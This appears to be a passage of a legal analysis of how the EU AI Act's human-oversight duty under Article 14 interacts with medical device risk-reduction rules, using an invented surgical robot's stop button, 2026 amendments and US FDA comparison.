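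The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), a medical device containing AI is high-risk only if a notified body has to assess it. This excludes many devices in the lowest risk class, as well as devices that a hospital makes for its own use. A hospital that wrote its own insulin-dosing software might therefore have to reduce the software's risks without having to meet Article 14.

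### Ways to read the two duties together

Lawyers could treat oversight as a duty separate from risk reduction. The AI Act lists it as a requirement in its own right, and its purposes include protecting fundamental rights. A patient may therefore have an interest in human control even when it prevents no injuries. MDCG 2025-6 also tells manufacturers to comply fully with both laws. The drafting history supports this reading because the final Article 14 leaves out the exception in the European Parliament's draft, quoted earlier, for interference that would increase the risks.

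If oversight is a separate duty, a manufacturer can't sell a robot that nobody can stop, even if that is the safest design. In the invented risk file, this duty doesn't increase injuries, because a delayed stop is safer than no stop. But suppose the robot often misjudged when it was safe to stop, so that the delayed stop led to 13 injuries instead of 5. The manufacturer would have to give up the robot or sell a version that injured 3 more patients in every 10,000 than the one without a button. That result is hard to reconcile with Article 14, under which oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

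That aim is the best argument for treating oversight as one risk measure among others, a reading that the answer to Question 19 partly supports. The manufacturer would compare the stop button with better sensors, force limits and slower movement, and leave it out if it did more harm than good. But then the manufacturer's own estimates would determine whether anyone could stop its machine. A company that overestimated how often surgeons would stop the machine needlessly could remove the button, and would then have no data on how surgeons would have used it. Article 14 would also add very little to the Medical Device Regulation, and courts are usually reluctant to read a provision so that it has almost no effect.

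Proportionality can reconcile the duties to allow oversight and reduce risk in most cases. People would always be able to oversee the robot, but how they controlled it could depend on what it was doing. For example, the stop button might stop the robot immediately between stitches, but let it finish any stitch it had already started.

Shojaei and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the prostate software. They point out that oversight could mean either checking each output or making sure the system works properly, and that having an expert review every scan would defeat the software's purpose. They think routine review may be unnecessary if safeguards are in place and the software rules out cancer about as reliably as an expert.

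Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for applying the whole AI Act in proportion to risk. He says the Act is presented as risk-based but doesn't weigh risks against benefits and relies too little on evidence. He thinks the Commission's guidelines and further legislation, along with technical standards, could correct this. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association whose members could gain from lighter rules, supported the paper.

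It seems best to read the stop button requirement as subject to proportionality, because this gives effect to all of Article 14's wording, including the halt in a safe state. But proportionality probably can't justify a robot that nobody can stop, because the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the list of things overseers must be able to do, while the basic duty to make effective oversight possible comes before that list.

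Some cases would remain hard. Suppose a second press of the button froze the robot at once, and this lowered injuries caused by faults from 4 to 3 in every 10,000 operations but raised injuries caused by needless stops from 1 to 5. The total would rise from 5 to 8. Someone who thinks the surgeon must make the final decision might accept the 3 extra injuries, while someone who values oversight only because it protects patients would not. Both could call their preferred design commensurate with the risk.

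### After the 2026 amendments

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026). They did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed its application to medical devices. It will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices and similar products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*).

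Until then, the manufacturer of the artery robot has to reduce risk but doesn't have to meet Article 14. It would gain little by waiting if the figures in the risk file were right, because the duty to reduce risk already favours a delayed stop over no stop. The amendments also extend the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to medical AI, which could help manufacturers get better figures before a device goes on sale.

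Manufacturers had hoped for a larger change, and the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of related product laws. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, so their own laws have to supply the requirements. Taylor Wessing reports that the final agreement rejected the move. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, confirms that devices remain subject to both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The move would have left the artery robot without an explicit oversight duty unless lawmakers had added one to that regulation.

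The question may come back because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), made separately in December 2025, would revise the device laws and change the AI Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing expected how the laws fit together to be decided mainly through this revision. Hogan Lovells found it unclear whether the oversight duty would still apply to medical devices under the proposal, but it expects oversight to remain a core principle and advises manufacturers to design for it.

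The July amendments also let the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where a Section A law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

An exemption from the oversight duty may be possible even though the Medical Device Regulation has no such duty, because the test compares the protection the laws give rather than their wording. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce risk already leads to the delayed stop and so protects patients just as well. Anyone who values oversight for reasons other than safety would answer that device law offers nothing equivalent. The Commission would have to take a position on what oversight is for in order to decide on an exemption.

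The Commission must also request technical standards that make it easier to comply with both laws. These could settle questions that MDCG 2025-6 leaves open, such as how many seconds a delayed stop may take.

### Whether a surgical robot is a machine

Lawmakers did move machinery to Section B, and a surgical robot is partly a machine. In June 2026, before the amendments became law, Sidley argued that AI that moves a robot's arm, avoids collisions or limits force might count as part of the machinery. AI that analyses images, recognises tissue or guides the surgeon is much more likely to count as part of the medical device. The firm doubts that a whole surgical robot could avoid the high-risk rules, but manufacturers may have to classify each AI function separately.

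A delayed stop would be awkward to divide between machinery rules and medical device rules. Halting the arm is motion control, which might count as machinery. Telling whether the needle is clear of the artery wall depends on recognising tissue, which probably belongs to the medical device. If different rules covered the two parts, the manufacturer might prove separately that the arm halts within a tenth of a second and that the software recognises arteries, without showing that the patient is safe when the robot stops.

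The dispute may not matter much for oversight, because the amendments require the Commission to add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including oversight. These should apply by 2 August 2028, so a manufacturer that classified its arm control as machinery would probably face similar rules from about the same time. The patient could bring a product liability claim under either classification.

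### The same choice in the US

In the US, the FDA would mainly weigh the artery robot's probable benefits against its probable risks, because US device law has no separate oversight duty like Article 14. The FDA has authorised IDx-DR to clear patients without anyone checking the result, so it doesn't require human involvement in every case, though its nonbinding guidance on closed-loop devices favours letting users take over. With the invented figures, the manufacturer would have its strongest case for the delayed stop in both the US and the EU. If further tests showed that the robot was safest when nobody could stop it, the manufacturer could at least present that evidence to the FDA, but in the EU after August 2028 the same design would probably breach Article 14.
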